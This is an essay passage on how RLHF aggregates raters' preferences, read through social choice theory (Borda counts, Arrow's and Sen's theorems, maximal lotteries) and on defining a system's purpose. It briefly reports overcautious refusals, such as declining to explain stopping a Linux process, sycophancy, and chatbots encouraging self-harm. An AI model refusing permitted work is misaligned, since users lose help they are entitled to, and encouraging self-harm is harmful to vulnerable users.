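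Public purchasing could correct some of this. As a paying customer, the agency can demand a system that serves claimants, for instance by tying part of the price to how many eligible people receive the benefit. The developer would then have a commercial reason to prefer the full reply. But the officials who write the contract also have a budget to protect, and they may settle for a system that reduces phone calls.

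## When the intended beneficiaries disagree

Suppose the agency and the AI company agree that the housing benefit chatbot is for claimants. Claimants still want different things from it. Some want a two-line answer, some want every exception spelled out, and some care mostly about not being made to feel stupid. A developer who trains one model for all of them has to combine their judgments, and RLHF combines them into a single reward function.

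RLHF projects reported agreement rates of 63% to 77% between 2020 and 2022, but these rates don't show how disagreement is spread across questions. Agreement of 70% could mean that a minority dissents on every question, with raters splitting about 82 to 18, or that raters are unanimous on 40% of questions and evenly divided on the other 60%.

Standard reward models treat both as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) disputes this, citing a decade of research that also traces disagreement to ambiguous questions, personal interpretation and differences in values. Some disagreement surely is carelessness, but treating all of it that way has odd results, as an example with just five raters shows.

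### A third reply changes the winner

The user who is panicking about a presentation could get a warm reply (*a*), a blunt reply (*b*), or the blunt reply with a clumsy extra paragraph (*c*). Three raters rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and two rank *b* over *c* over *a*. Each rater compares every pair, which makes 15 comparisons.

| Reply | Wins against *a* | Wins against *b* | Wins against *c* | Total |
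|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (warm) | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| *b* (blunt) | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| *c* (blunt and padded) | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

In head-to-head votes, *a* beats each of the others by 3 to 2, which makes it what social choice theorists call a *Condorcet winner*. But *b* has the most wins when all five people's pairwise choices are added up. Ranking options by this total is called the *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in exactly this way if it has unlimited data, is trained on every pair equally often and can give each answer its own score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings, with colours instead of replies, to show that RLHF can overrule a majority.

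Fitting the formula to these 15 comparisons puts *b* about 0.31 above *a*. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the blunt reply to the warm one, when only 40% do. With equal starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, as in the 60/40 example, the best solution gives the blunt reply about 95% of the time. If the developer removes *c*, the same five people's preferences produce a model that gives the warm reply 98% of the time. None of them ranked *c* first or changed their mind about the warm and blunt replies. Including *c* changed the result only because all five preferred *b* to it.

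One can defend *b* because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people put *a* last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, explains that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority behind them. Critics of the Borda count complain that this rewards blandness. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, which would be evidence of broad appeal if *c* were a substantially different reply, but here it shows only that people dislike padding.

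Language models constantly produce near-duplicates like *b* and *c*, so the outcome can depend on how many paraphrases of each answer happened to be in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. It works, but someone has to specify how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Data cleaning can change the winner as well. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so *a* again comes first, with two wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if only one person labels each pair. This offers limited reassurance, because one person's label may not be what most people would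 have chosen.

Raters who understand the counting rule can also exploit it. If two of the three who favour the warm reply pretend to prefer *c* to *b*, the total for *b* falls to 5 and *a* wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive to misreport is a general feature of RLHF with many raters. Most contractors probably don't know or care enough to try it, but an organised group rating answers about its own cause might.

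### How much people care

Comparisons record which option someone prefers but not by how much. This can do serious harm when a system is trained on comparisons from many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they prefer, and most come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

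Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off, and that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to each of them but 20 points more useful to each of the poorer students (the points are invented). Mentioning the grant raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but 80% of the customers prefer the answer that leaves it out. The comparison data would be the same if the mention were worth only half a point to each of the poorer students.

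*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much value users can lose because this information is missing. *Distortion* is the best average value a model could give its users, divided by the average value the trained model gives them. At a distortion of 3, users get a third of what was possible. Surprisingly, the guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable. If raters waver between similar answers and choose firmly between very different ones, the frequency of their choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are. When raters always pick the better answer, however small the difference, their choices show only which answer they prefer.

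If η measures how sharply raters respond to differences in value, then for large η no method using one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. RLHF without its penalty term has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst-case bounds. Still, some of the loss comes from the kind of data developers collect, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

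Asking people for scores could show how strongly they feel, but there is no common unit for comparing one person's 7 with another's, and people may exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median prevents this manipulation, but it also makes the strength of a minority's feelings irrelevant again. Halpern and colleagues suggest more modest improvements, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long they take to decide.

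Even if we knew exactly how strongly people preferred each response, we would still have to make a moral choice. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first response. Data about raters cannot show whether that preference is right.

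### Two impossibility theorems

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings has every property that people tend to expect of a fair one. The method must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Arrow showed that any method meeting these three conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

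The Borda count breaks independence, as the padded reply showed. Majority voting on each pair respects independence, but the group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each rater's are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, another *b* over *c* over *a*, and a third *c* over *a* over *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

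Amartya Sen later proved that no rule can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one private matter, for every possible set of preferences. In his example, there is one copy of a racy novel. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If nobody reads the book, the acquaintance loses his right to read what he likes. If the prude reads it, the prude loses his right not to. If the acquaintance reads it, the outcome violates a unanimous preference, because both men would rather the prude read it.

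Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to RLHF. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems while treating all raters equally, even if the raters represent the users perfectly. Mishra concludes from Sen's that a democratic procedure cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, so "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems narrowly aligned to particular groups.

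The theorems are sound, but the theorems alone don't support these conclusions. Arrow's theorem does not rule out a good compromise. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual way to avoid dictators is to weaken independence, and many rules do so. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules pick three different winners. This supports Mishra's claim that no rule is uniquely correct, but it doesn't show that all the rules are bad, and countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

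Arrow's theorem also requires the method to handle every possible set of rankings, but real disagreements often follow a simpler pattern. If people differ only about how long a reply should be, and each likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal length, cycles cannot occur and the median person's ideal wins. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) shows that majority voting on two-option issues works well even when only a sample of people vote on a sample of issues, though "well" here means agreeing with as many people as possible, regardless of how much each has at stake. For three or more options, the paper proves new impossibility results similar to Arrow's.

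*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines another difference between an election and a training run. Voters choose from a short list, but a language model can give an endless variety of replies and its raters see very few of them, so most of its behaviour comes from generalisation. This gives developers problems to solve in addition to the one Arrow identified.

The conclusion from Sen's theorem is weaker. Mishra's illustration, about whether a model should call a political party fascist, doesn't produce the contradiction, because one order of the three outputs satisfies everybody's claims under the rankings given. The theorem doesn't depend on that illustration, but it concerns what a rule can guarantee for all possible preferences, so it doesn't show that any system built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". The conflict in Sen's example also arises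 because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A chatbot can give different users different replies, and its developer can ignore what one user would like another to be told.

Narrow alignment doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, since a small group can disagree about three options as easily as a large one. The recommendation to publish the voting rule is more defensible. In the five-rater case, an outsider could not tell which reply the raters' judgments would favour without knowing whether the developer had reduced the votes to majorities.

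### What else can go wrong in a single reward function

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) later proved more specific results than Mishra's in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They show that a reward function can match all of a group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. With three or more raters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of possible answers grows. The chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero, and with three raters it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

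These results assume that people draw their rankings at random from a distribution in which every order has some chance. Real raters have more in common than that, and nearly all prefer a coherent reply to gibberish. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if people agree on the best one. So the proofs show that we should expect cycles among many answers of similar quality, but not how often they affect a deployed model. The five-rater group has no cycle, so a reward function that matches its majorities exists, but standard training still ranks *b* first.

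*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The Borda count would never do this. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters instead of setting each one freely, so the parameters that best fit the bulk of the comparisons may get a unanimous one wrong. The proof covers linear reward models, and Halpern and colleagues report that others have extended it to richer ones.

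How worrying this is depends on how often it happens, which an existence proof can't show. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the construction uses pairs of answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount, where a mistake might matter very little. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) looks for the smallest adjustments to individual answers that would restore such guarantees.

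Training methods that skip the reward model still face the problem of aggregating preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers think of it as one.

### Choosing a better rule

If RLHF already works like an election, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank each set of responses, then combining the rankings with a stated rule before training begins. In another version, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a sample that represents the people affected. Either way, outsiders could see the rule and argue about it. They could also ask whether more experienced evaluators' votes should count for more, a question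 Conitzer and colleagues leave open.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule called *maximal lotteries*. It gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it in majority votes on average. An answer that beats all the others gets 100%, and in the three-person cycle each answer gets a third. They prove that an existing technique, *Nash learning from human feedback*, approximates this rule. The technique trains a model to produce answers that people would prefer to a rival model's, without using reward scores. In small experiments, the technique followed majorities where standard RLHF did not. It also achieves the lowest worst-case distortion that anonymous comparisons allow.

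For the five raters, Nash learning fixes the problem with the padded reply, since the warm reply wins with or without it, but the warm reply then wins every time. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but by their own theorem it does so only when no answer beats all the others. If 60% prefer warmth and 40% bluntness, Nash learning never gives the blunt reply, whereas ordinary RLHF with a heavy enough penalty would give it 40% of the time. Choosing answers at random seems fair enough for a question about the best film ever made, but two claimants with identical circumstances should not get different advice about their rent by chance.

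### Separate and personal models

Much disagreement doesn't need to be resolved if people don't have to share a model. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up and go to two. Developers could likewise train separate models for different countries or communities, or for groups of people who express similar preferences. Personalisation goes further by adapting to each user. Fitting a whole model to each user would take too much data, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey place everyone in a shared space of preferences and estimate each person's position from a few choices.

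Personalisation is clearly the right answer for tone. A person who likes blunt advice can have it without affecting anyone else, and nobody needs to work out what the majority wants. It also addresses much of Mishra's concern about private preferences. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

Personalisation doesn't help when people have to live with the same decision. An agency cannot apply one eligibility rule to claimants who favour generosity and another to those who favour thrift, and Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government adopting two systems would in effect be splitting the country. Separate systems may also conflict with one another. A personal model also considers only its user's preferences, even when its output affects other people. If a landlord asks for help writing to a tenant who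 is behind on the rent, a model fitted perfectly to the landlord takes no account of what the tenant would prefer.

### Showing several views

A model can also report a disagreement instead of settling it. It might list three common answers to a contested question, or draft a statement that people on different sides could accept. This suits questions of opinion, where a single confident answer would mislead people about how much others disagree. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed for diversity can still produce only one approved answer if the last stage of training selects a single target.

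Somebody has to decide which views get onto the list. People disagree about abortion and about whether vaccines cause autism, but most developers would treat the two questions differently, and a count of opinions can't justify the difference. The approach also stops working when a system has to act. A chatbot can describe three attitudes to claiming benefits, but it has to either mention the exception to the income limit or leave it out. If it listed every possible exception, the woman with the reduced hours would struggle to find the one she needs.

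*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It builds reward models of individual people and has a jury of these models vote on a varied set of candidate responses. Ideally, the jury would represent everyone affected by the decision. In the trial version, jurors were drawn at random from the pool, with equal numbers from each time period, and the paper leaves better selection methods to later work.

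### Who gets a vote

That gap is hard to fill, because changing the electorate can change the result under any rule. If two people who rank *b* over *c* over *a* join the five raters, *b* beats *a* by 4 to 3 and *c* by 7 to 0, so *b* wins under the Borda count, pairwise majority voting and maximal lotteries. If the two original raters who prefer *b* to *a* leave instead, the remaining three are unanimous for *a*. Better aggregation cannot correct for having asked the wrong people, and the proofs in this field all take the set of voters as given.

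Building separate models for different groups requires someone to decide which groups get one and who belongs to each. With personal models, only the user counts. If a model lists several views, those views have to come from some population. In the college example, the company's customers vote to drop the Pell Grant. If everyone considering college voted, the voters would include more people who need the grant, such as those who couldn't afford the chatbot.

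Conitzer and colleagues start with the people a system will affect, and add that others may have to speak for small children and animals. They suggest choosing participants from this population by methods such as random selection, as for a citizens' assembly, or elections. This is a sensible starting point, but who is affected can depend on what the system does. If the benefits chatbot mentions the exception, more people claim and other claimants wait longer, whereas those other claimants are unaffected if it doesn't. The developer would therefore need to know the result of a vote on whether to mention the exception before deciding who could take part.

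Who is affected by a decision depends on which option is chosen, so limiting the vote to those affected is circular. Including everyone who might be affected under any option avoids this, but it makes the electorate enormous and gives a person who might wait an extra day the same vote as one who might lose her home. Weighting votes by stakes would help if people could agree on the stakes. They can't settle who votes by voting, since someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. The arguments for giving the decision to citizens, or to whoever is bound by the result, concern political authority, which aggregation rules don't address.

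A developer can at least find out how much the result depends on whom it counts. Using a model that predicts how different kinds of people would judge a response, it could simulate the same vote among customers, residents of a country and an estimate of everyone affected. If all three groups pick the same reply, the developer doesn't need to settle who should vote before training the AI system. It could also identify and publish the replies that depend on which group votes.

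## Which purposes a system should serve

Even if customers, residents and everyone else affected agreed on every reply the housing benefit chatbot should give, nobody would have asked them whether the agency should run a chatbot at all, or whether this one should also advise people about debt. The agency's contract settles some of this, because it pays only for advice on housing benefit. A general-purpose chatbot has no such contract, and it answers questions about panic attacks, algebra problems and eviction notices alike.

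### Four senses of purpose

Arguments about what a system is for often confuse four things: its *intended purpose*, which the developer or deployer states; its *permitted use*, which is whatever the law and the companies' rules allow; its *actual use*, which is what people do with it; and its *social function*, which is the role it comes to play in some wider practice. A rough way to identify the social function is to ask what people would have to replace if the system vanished.

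A navigation app's social function can differ greatly from what drivers use it for. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions Los Gatos, California, where routing algorithms recommend a shortcut that stops saving time when many drivers take it. Each driver uses the app as its makers intended, to arrive sooner, but together they jam the suburban roads. The app's social function now includes helping to determine how much traffic those roads carry.

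The following example is invented, but its details are plausible. A company sells a chatbot as an assistant for everyday tasks.

| Topic | Intended purpose | Permitted use | Actual use | Social function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Everyday help; the company says it offers no therapy | Talking about feelings, without diagnosis | A man writes to it every night about his divorce | Company for people on a waiting list |
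| Homework | Everyday help, including "learning" | Explaining and drafting | A pupil hands in its essay | Homework stops showing teachers what pupils can do |
| Legal advice | Everyday help | General information, with a warning to see a lawyer | A tenant drafts her defence against eviction | The only legal help some tenants get |

The distinctions matter most for homework. Its social function changes even if nearly all pupils are honest, because the teacher can no longer tell which pupils wrote their own essays. A survey of how pupils use the chatbot would not show this change.

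People use chatbots for therapy even when the systems were not intended for it, and a disclaimer does little to prevent this. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) cite several press reports of chatbots that encouraged users towards suicide or self-harm, in some cases with explicit instructions. They add that it is hard to say how much sycophancy from RLHF contributed to any one case.

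The categories also overlap. If the company learns from its logs that thousands of people write to the chatbot in distress, and trains the next version to answer them better, it has begun to build for that use, regardless of its disclaimer. For legal questions, it is also hard to separate what the company permits from what it forbids. Telling a tenant that landlords must give notice is information, and telling her that her own landlord failed to do so is advice, but she needs both facts.

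Actual use is the hardest of the four for outsiders to learn about. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 where Rishi Bommasani presented an index that rates AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. Developers were most secretive about what happened after release, and none disclosed the downstream impact of its flagship model. That finding is three years old, and even complete figures would need careful reading, because a small share of use can still be a large number of conversations. If 2% of a service's 500 million weekly conversations concerned emotional distress (both numbers are invented), that would be ten million conversations a week.

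### Intended purpose in European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) intends for it, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Systems meant to grade pupils' work or help judges interpret the law are generally high-risk. A chatbot sold for everyday tasks does not become high-risk merely because a pupil or a tenant relies on it.

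Someone who gives a system a new purpose can take on the provider's duties. For instance, a school that turns an ordinary chatbot into a grading system may be held responsible for it as though the school had put it on the market.

General-purpose models fit badly into a scheme like this, so the Act has separate rules for them. It defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It mainly requires their developers to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, with further duties for models that pose systemic risks. These separate rules are sensible, but a definition that depends on how a company describes its product gives the company a reason to be vague. A company that advertises a grading tool takes on obligations that another may avoid by selling "an assistant" that teachers can use for grading.

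### What raters never see

Raters do not decide which purposes a system should serve. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues note in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that the prompts come from a predefined dataset, so somebody has already decided that, for example, a tenant's legal question belongs in the training data. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers commonly turn each ranking into a chosen and a rejected answer without regard to how good the answers were on average. If two answers both give the tenant very bad legal advice, one of them is still marked as chosen.

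The mathematics of RLHF shows that the omission is complete. Only the gap between two scores matters, and both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so one can add a different number to the scores for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The term *c*(*x*) cancels out of every comparison, so the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly as well as before. It also cancels in the final step. The best solution for the new scores is

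$$\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

because the factor *e* to the power *c*(*x*)/β appears in every term above and below the line. Set *c* to −1,000 for every legal question, which is about as firmly as a score can express that the system has no business answering them. The loss stays the same, and so does the ideal model. Raters' comparisons cannot contain this judgment, and the training objective could not act on it if they did.

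RLHF can restrict what a system is used for, because one of the two answers that raters compare may be a refusal. If raters prefer a reply that declines to advise a tenant and gives her the number of a legal aid office, the model will learn to refuse. But raters can choose a refusal only if the model happened to produce one or the developer wrote one in. Even then, they are only choosing what this system says next. They cannot decide that the company should stop advertising to tenants, or that someone should answer the phone at the legal aid office.

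Refusals can also do harm. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe a system so cautious that it won't tell a story about a trans person or explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. They argue that choosing which requests to refuse without involving users or their representatives risks paternalism. They also object that developers often equate helpfulness with not being evasive, which leaves out help that involves questioning the request, as good tutoring often does.

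Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a newer technique that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues welcome, lets raters experience the later consequences of a conversation before they judge it. A rater who sees the tenant lose her case would judge the confident answer differently. This should produce better legal advice, but the rater is still only comparing answers.

### The curse of flexibility

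Without a purpose, it is also hard to say what a system has to get right. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues borrow an idea from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of *system safety*, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. Physical materials limit what a machine can do, which keeps its designers from attempting too much. Software has few such limits, so people can build far more than they can build safely. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*. She traces many serious accidents to flawed requirements and to software so complex that "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do".

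A requirement, in this sense, is a statement precise enough that a test can show when the system has failed to meet it. For example, the housing benefit chatbot could be required to mention the exception to every claimant whose income has just fallen. The agency can test this by inventing 500 such claimants, running their conversations with the chatbot and counting how many times it leaves the exception out.

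At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding requirements like this. Its users start from the losses that people want to avoid, map who controls what, and then look for actions that could lead to a loss and the circumstances that could cause those actions. In the benefits case, the loss might be that an eligible family loses its home. The unsafe action is leaving out the exception, and one possible circumstance is that the law changed and nobody updated the chatbot. The method assumes that its users have some control over the system and already know which losses matter to them. Valenzuela and Harding note that it may therefore work less well for chatbots, since both what people type and what the system replies are so open-ended.

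Some requirements apply to a system whatever its purpose. No chatbot should invent court cases or explain how to make nerve gas. But many others involve a trade-off between kinds of error, and the right balance depends on the use. Arzberger and colleagues contrast lending, where mistakenly approving a loan can push someone into debt, with medicine, where missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm.

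The everyday chatbot faces the same problem when it tries to detect users in danger. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who mention feeling hopeless are at serious risk (the figures here are invented). With a sensitive setting, the system recognises 18 of them but also interrupts 200 others with a crisis message. With a less sensitive setting, it recognises 10 and interrupts 20 others. A service for people in distress should probably choose the sensitive setting. A homework helper, whose users say "this essay makes me want to die" out of frustration, might reasonably choose the less sensitive one. An engineer who has to pick a single setting for "everyday tasks" has no basis for choosing between them.

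Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see sycophancy as partly a case of the same curse. Agreeing with the user is useful in some contexts and harmful in others, and they doubt that a general system can reliably tell these contexts apart, however much RLHF it receives. They may be too pessimistic, since models keep getting better at recognising context. But a model that correctly recognises a conversation as something like therapy still needs a standard for how to conduct it.

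This is why they prefer smaller, limited-purpose models. Engineers can write requirements for such models more easily, and the models can suit local needs while using far less computing power. The drawback is that someone has to think of the purpose first.

### Nobody fixed the uses of the computer

Defining an AI system's purposes in advance could rule out many valuable uses. Computers became valuable largely because nobody settled in advance what they were for. People used them to keep accounts, lay out newsletters, compose music and find old school friends. If a public body had required a list of purposes before anyone could sell a computer, the list would probably have included accounting but not the other uses. Planners favour the uses they can imagine and the people whose needs they already know, but some of the best uses of a general chatbot may come from someone with a rare disease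 or an unusual job.

I think this is right about computers, but the comparison helps the critics as well. — 

A hospital that needs to give a patient a morphine drip buys an infusion pump with a computer inside, and the manufacturer tests the pump against requirements for pumps. The chip inside can be general-purpose because someone later builds it into a product with a specific purpose. Similarly, a housing benefit chatbot uses a general model to do one job.

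When a general chatbot talks directly to someone in distress, nobody has taken that intermediate step. A chatbot also answers legal questions as fluently as someone who knows the law, so it can pass for an adviser in a way that a blank spreadsheet can't. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that RLHF strengthens this effect by making the output more humanlike, which can lead people to trust it too much.

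The argument that AI systems, like computers, don't need a purpose defined in advance still holds for many tasks, such as shortening a recipe or renaming a folder of photographs, where the user can check the result and bears the consequences. The case for defining a purpose is much stronger where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as in legal advice and therapy. It also applies to homework, because a pupil who has learned nothing may not find out until the exam.

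### Deciding what a system is for

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that a system's purpose should be decided near the start of development. It calls for a *sociotechnical specification*, which sets out whom the system should serve, what its purpose is, and how people will evaluate it and hold it accountable. Developers should not write this specification alone, because the people with a stake in the system may disagree about what problem it should solve.

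Dobbe and colleagues mainly argue that more data often can't settle such disagreements. They separate *normative uncertainty*, where a standard exists and the system has yet to learn it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have no agreed standard. They illustrate the difference with the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Someone who believes in an exact number will keep investigating until they find it, while someone who thinks "heap" has no exact boundary will say that people have to draw one. Dobbe and colleagues think much work on learning human values from behaviour resembles the search for the exact number.

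Teachers set homework, for example, partly so that pupils practise and partly to see what they can do. When pupils did their own work, one essay served both aims, so schools didn't have to rank them. A chatbot that helps with drafting may help pupils practise but ruin the essay as an assessment. No amount of data about pupils' preferences will show which aim takes priority, because the school never decided.

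Dobbe and colleagues take the term *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better and the two aren't equal, yet which one a person picks may matter a great deal. Chang wrote about individuals, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that hard choices become political among groups with different interests and unequal power.

They expect such choices to recur throughout development, and a school commissioning a tutoring system would face all of them. If the school consults everyone, it may never reach a decision, but if it consults only a few people, it may overlook the pupils who struggle most. The developers must then decide what information the system can use. For example, a tutor that reads typed answers has no information about who is typing. The finished system may meet its specification by raising scores on practice questions, yet fail in the classroom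 because pupils can't work without it. Once it is running, pupils need a way to get it changed or to stop using it without falling behind. If problems arise at any of these points, the developers should revisit the specification.

These questions are helpful, though Dobbe and colleagues present them as a conceptual framework, not a tested method. Their rule for keeping the framework manageable is to settle beforehand whatever would otherwise stop the system from working, and leave the rest for the people involved to interpret. They concentrate on systems that are critical to safety or serve as public infrastructure. A school or a benefits agency could plausibly follow the framework. It is much less clear how the maker of a general chatbot would, since the people with a stake in therapy, homework and legal advice include almost everybody.

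### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers align a system with the norms of its social role, which partly exist already, instead of with anyone's preferences. It adds that RLHF already works somewhat like this, although its practitioners describe it differently. Raters who say which answer follows the instructions better are making what the paper calls "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which are not reports of what they want for themselves. A judge at a dog show can similarly pick the best poodle without wanting a poodle.

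Roles can settle cases that preferences leave open. Suppose a pupil types "What's the answer to question 4?" An assistant should give the answer, a tutor should ask what the pupil has tried, and an exam supervisor should say nothing, even though the pupil wants the same thing each time. Teaching, therapy and law also have long traditions of argument about how to behave in such cases, and no such tradition exists for a new reward model.

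For general chatbots, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant. It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, and when options are hard to compare, it helps them choose without pretending that one is best. It considers the person's deeper values as well as their immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it may try to talk an angry user out of doing harm, and may refuse to help. These are suggestions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle the standard collectively.

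A general chatbot changes roles in the middle of a conversation. The man going through a divorce may ask for help with a letter to his wife, which is a secretary's job. Two messages later he describes his loneliness, and then he asks whether he can keep the house. Somebody has to decide which role's norms apply at each point. Developers could train a separate reward model for each value and weight them by context, or let users switch between modes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this only combines solutions to several narrow problems.

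Human roles also depend on institutions. Clients trust therapists and lawyers partly because a therapist answers to a licensing body and a lawyer can lose the right to practise. Training a chatbot on a therapist's norms teaches it to act like a therapist but does not make it accountable to a licensing body.

At the Stanford workshop, Mark Riedl argued that systems should conform to the norms of the community they work in. When the audience asked who decides those norms, Riedl answered that they are the norms of the group that interacts with the system. Valenzuela and Harding observe that this leaves open which part of the group gets to set them.

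A role also defines how to do a job well without settling whether anyone should do it. A system could be an excellent telemarketer whether or not it should be telemarketing at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list solving maths homework among the narrow tasks where a single reward score works reasonably well, since people know how to trade correctness against length. But somebody must first decide whether the system should solve the homework.

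### The option of not building

Sometimes the right decision may be not to build a system. Dobbe and colleagues say that if people continue to disagree, developers should keep open the option of not designing one. They link this to critics who consider some technologies unacceptable in any form, including one who compares facial recognition to plutonium. They also ask whether refusal can lead to a fairer society if nobody proposes an alternative.

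In their framework, this option comes up when developers are deciding what to model. By then a company may have hired a team and signed a contract, so it makes sense to raise the option earlier, while the alternatives are still realistic. For example, the agency could simplify its rules or employ more advisers, and the school could have pupils write their essays in class.

Not building a system can also harm people, depending on what help they would otherwise have. In a hypothetical city, 100 tenants face eviction, of whom 40 have a legal aid lawyer and 60 have nobody. With a lawyer, 60% of tenants keep their homes, compared with 40% with a chatbot and 30% with no help (the figures are invented). Without the chatbot, 42 tenants keep their homes. If the 60 who have nobody use it, the number rises to 48. But if the city then decides it no longer needs to fund legal aid, and all 100 rely on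 the chatbot, the number falls to 40. The chatbot gives the same advice in both cases, so testing its answers would not show whether it was worth building. That depends on its social function, in this case whether it supplements legal aid or replaces it.

Developers of general models have less choice about which purposes their systems serve. A developer can decline to build a therapy product, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will still be able to talk about grief. The developer can refuse such conversations, tolerate them or support them properly. If it tolerates them, people will rely on a system that nobody has tested for that use. If it refuses them, at least some people will go to a competitor, so one company's restraint may achieve less than it appears to.

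### Reward Reports

A system's purpose can change after launch, even if people chose it carefully. Gilbert and colleagues point out that developers often update systems with data collected while the systems are in use. If most of a chatbot's users ask about schoolwork, and the company takes its next training prompts from their conversations, the next version will probably be better at schoolwork, even if nobody decided that the chatbot is for schools.

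Gilbert and colleagues propose keeping track of such changes in a *Reward Report*. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) had introduced these reports as documentation that designers write beforehand, to complement "model cards" for trained models and "datasheets" for datasets. Gilbert and colleagues made the report a living document, in which designers record what the system optimises for, what they assume about its effects and what evidence would prove them wrong, then revise it as the system and its uses change. The objective deserves this attention because small differences in it change what the system does. The same traffic model recommends different routes depending on whether it minimises travel time or fuel, and a social network that promotes posts likely to attract long comments will look quite different from one that promotes posts likely to attract "likes".

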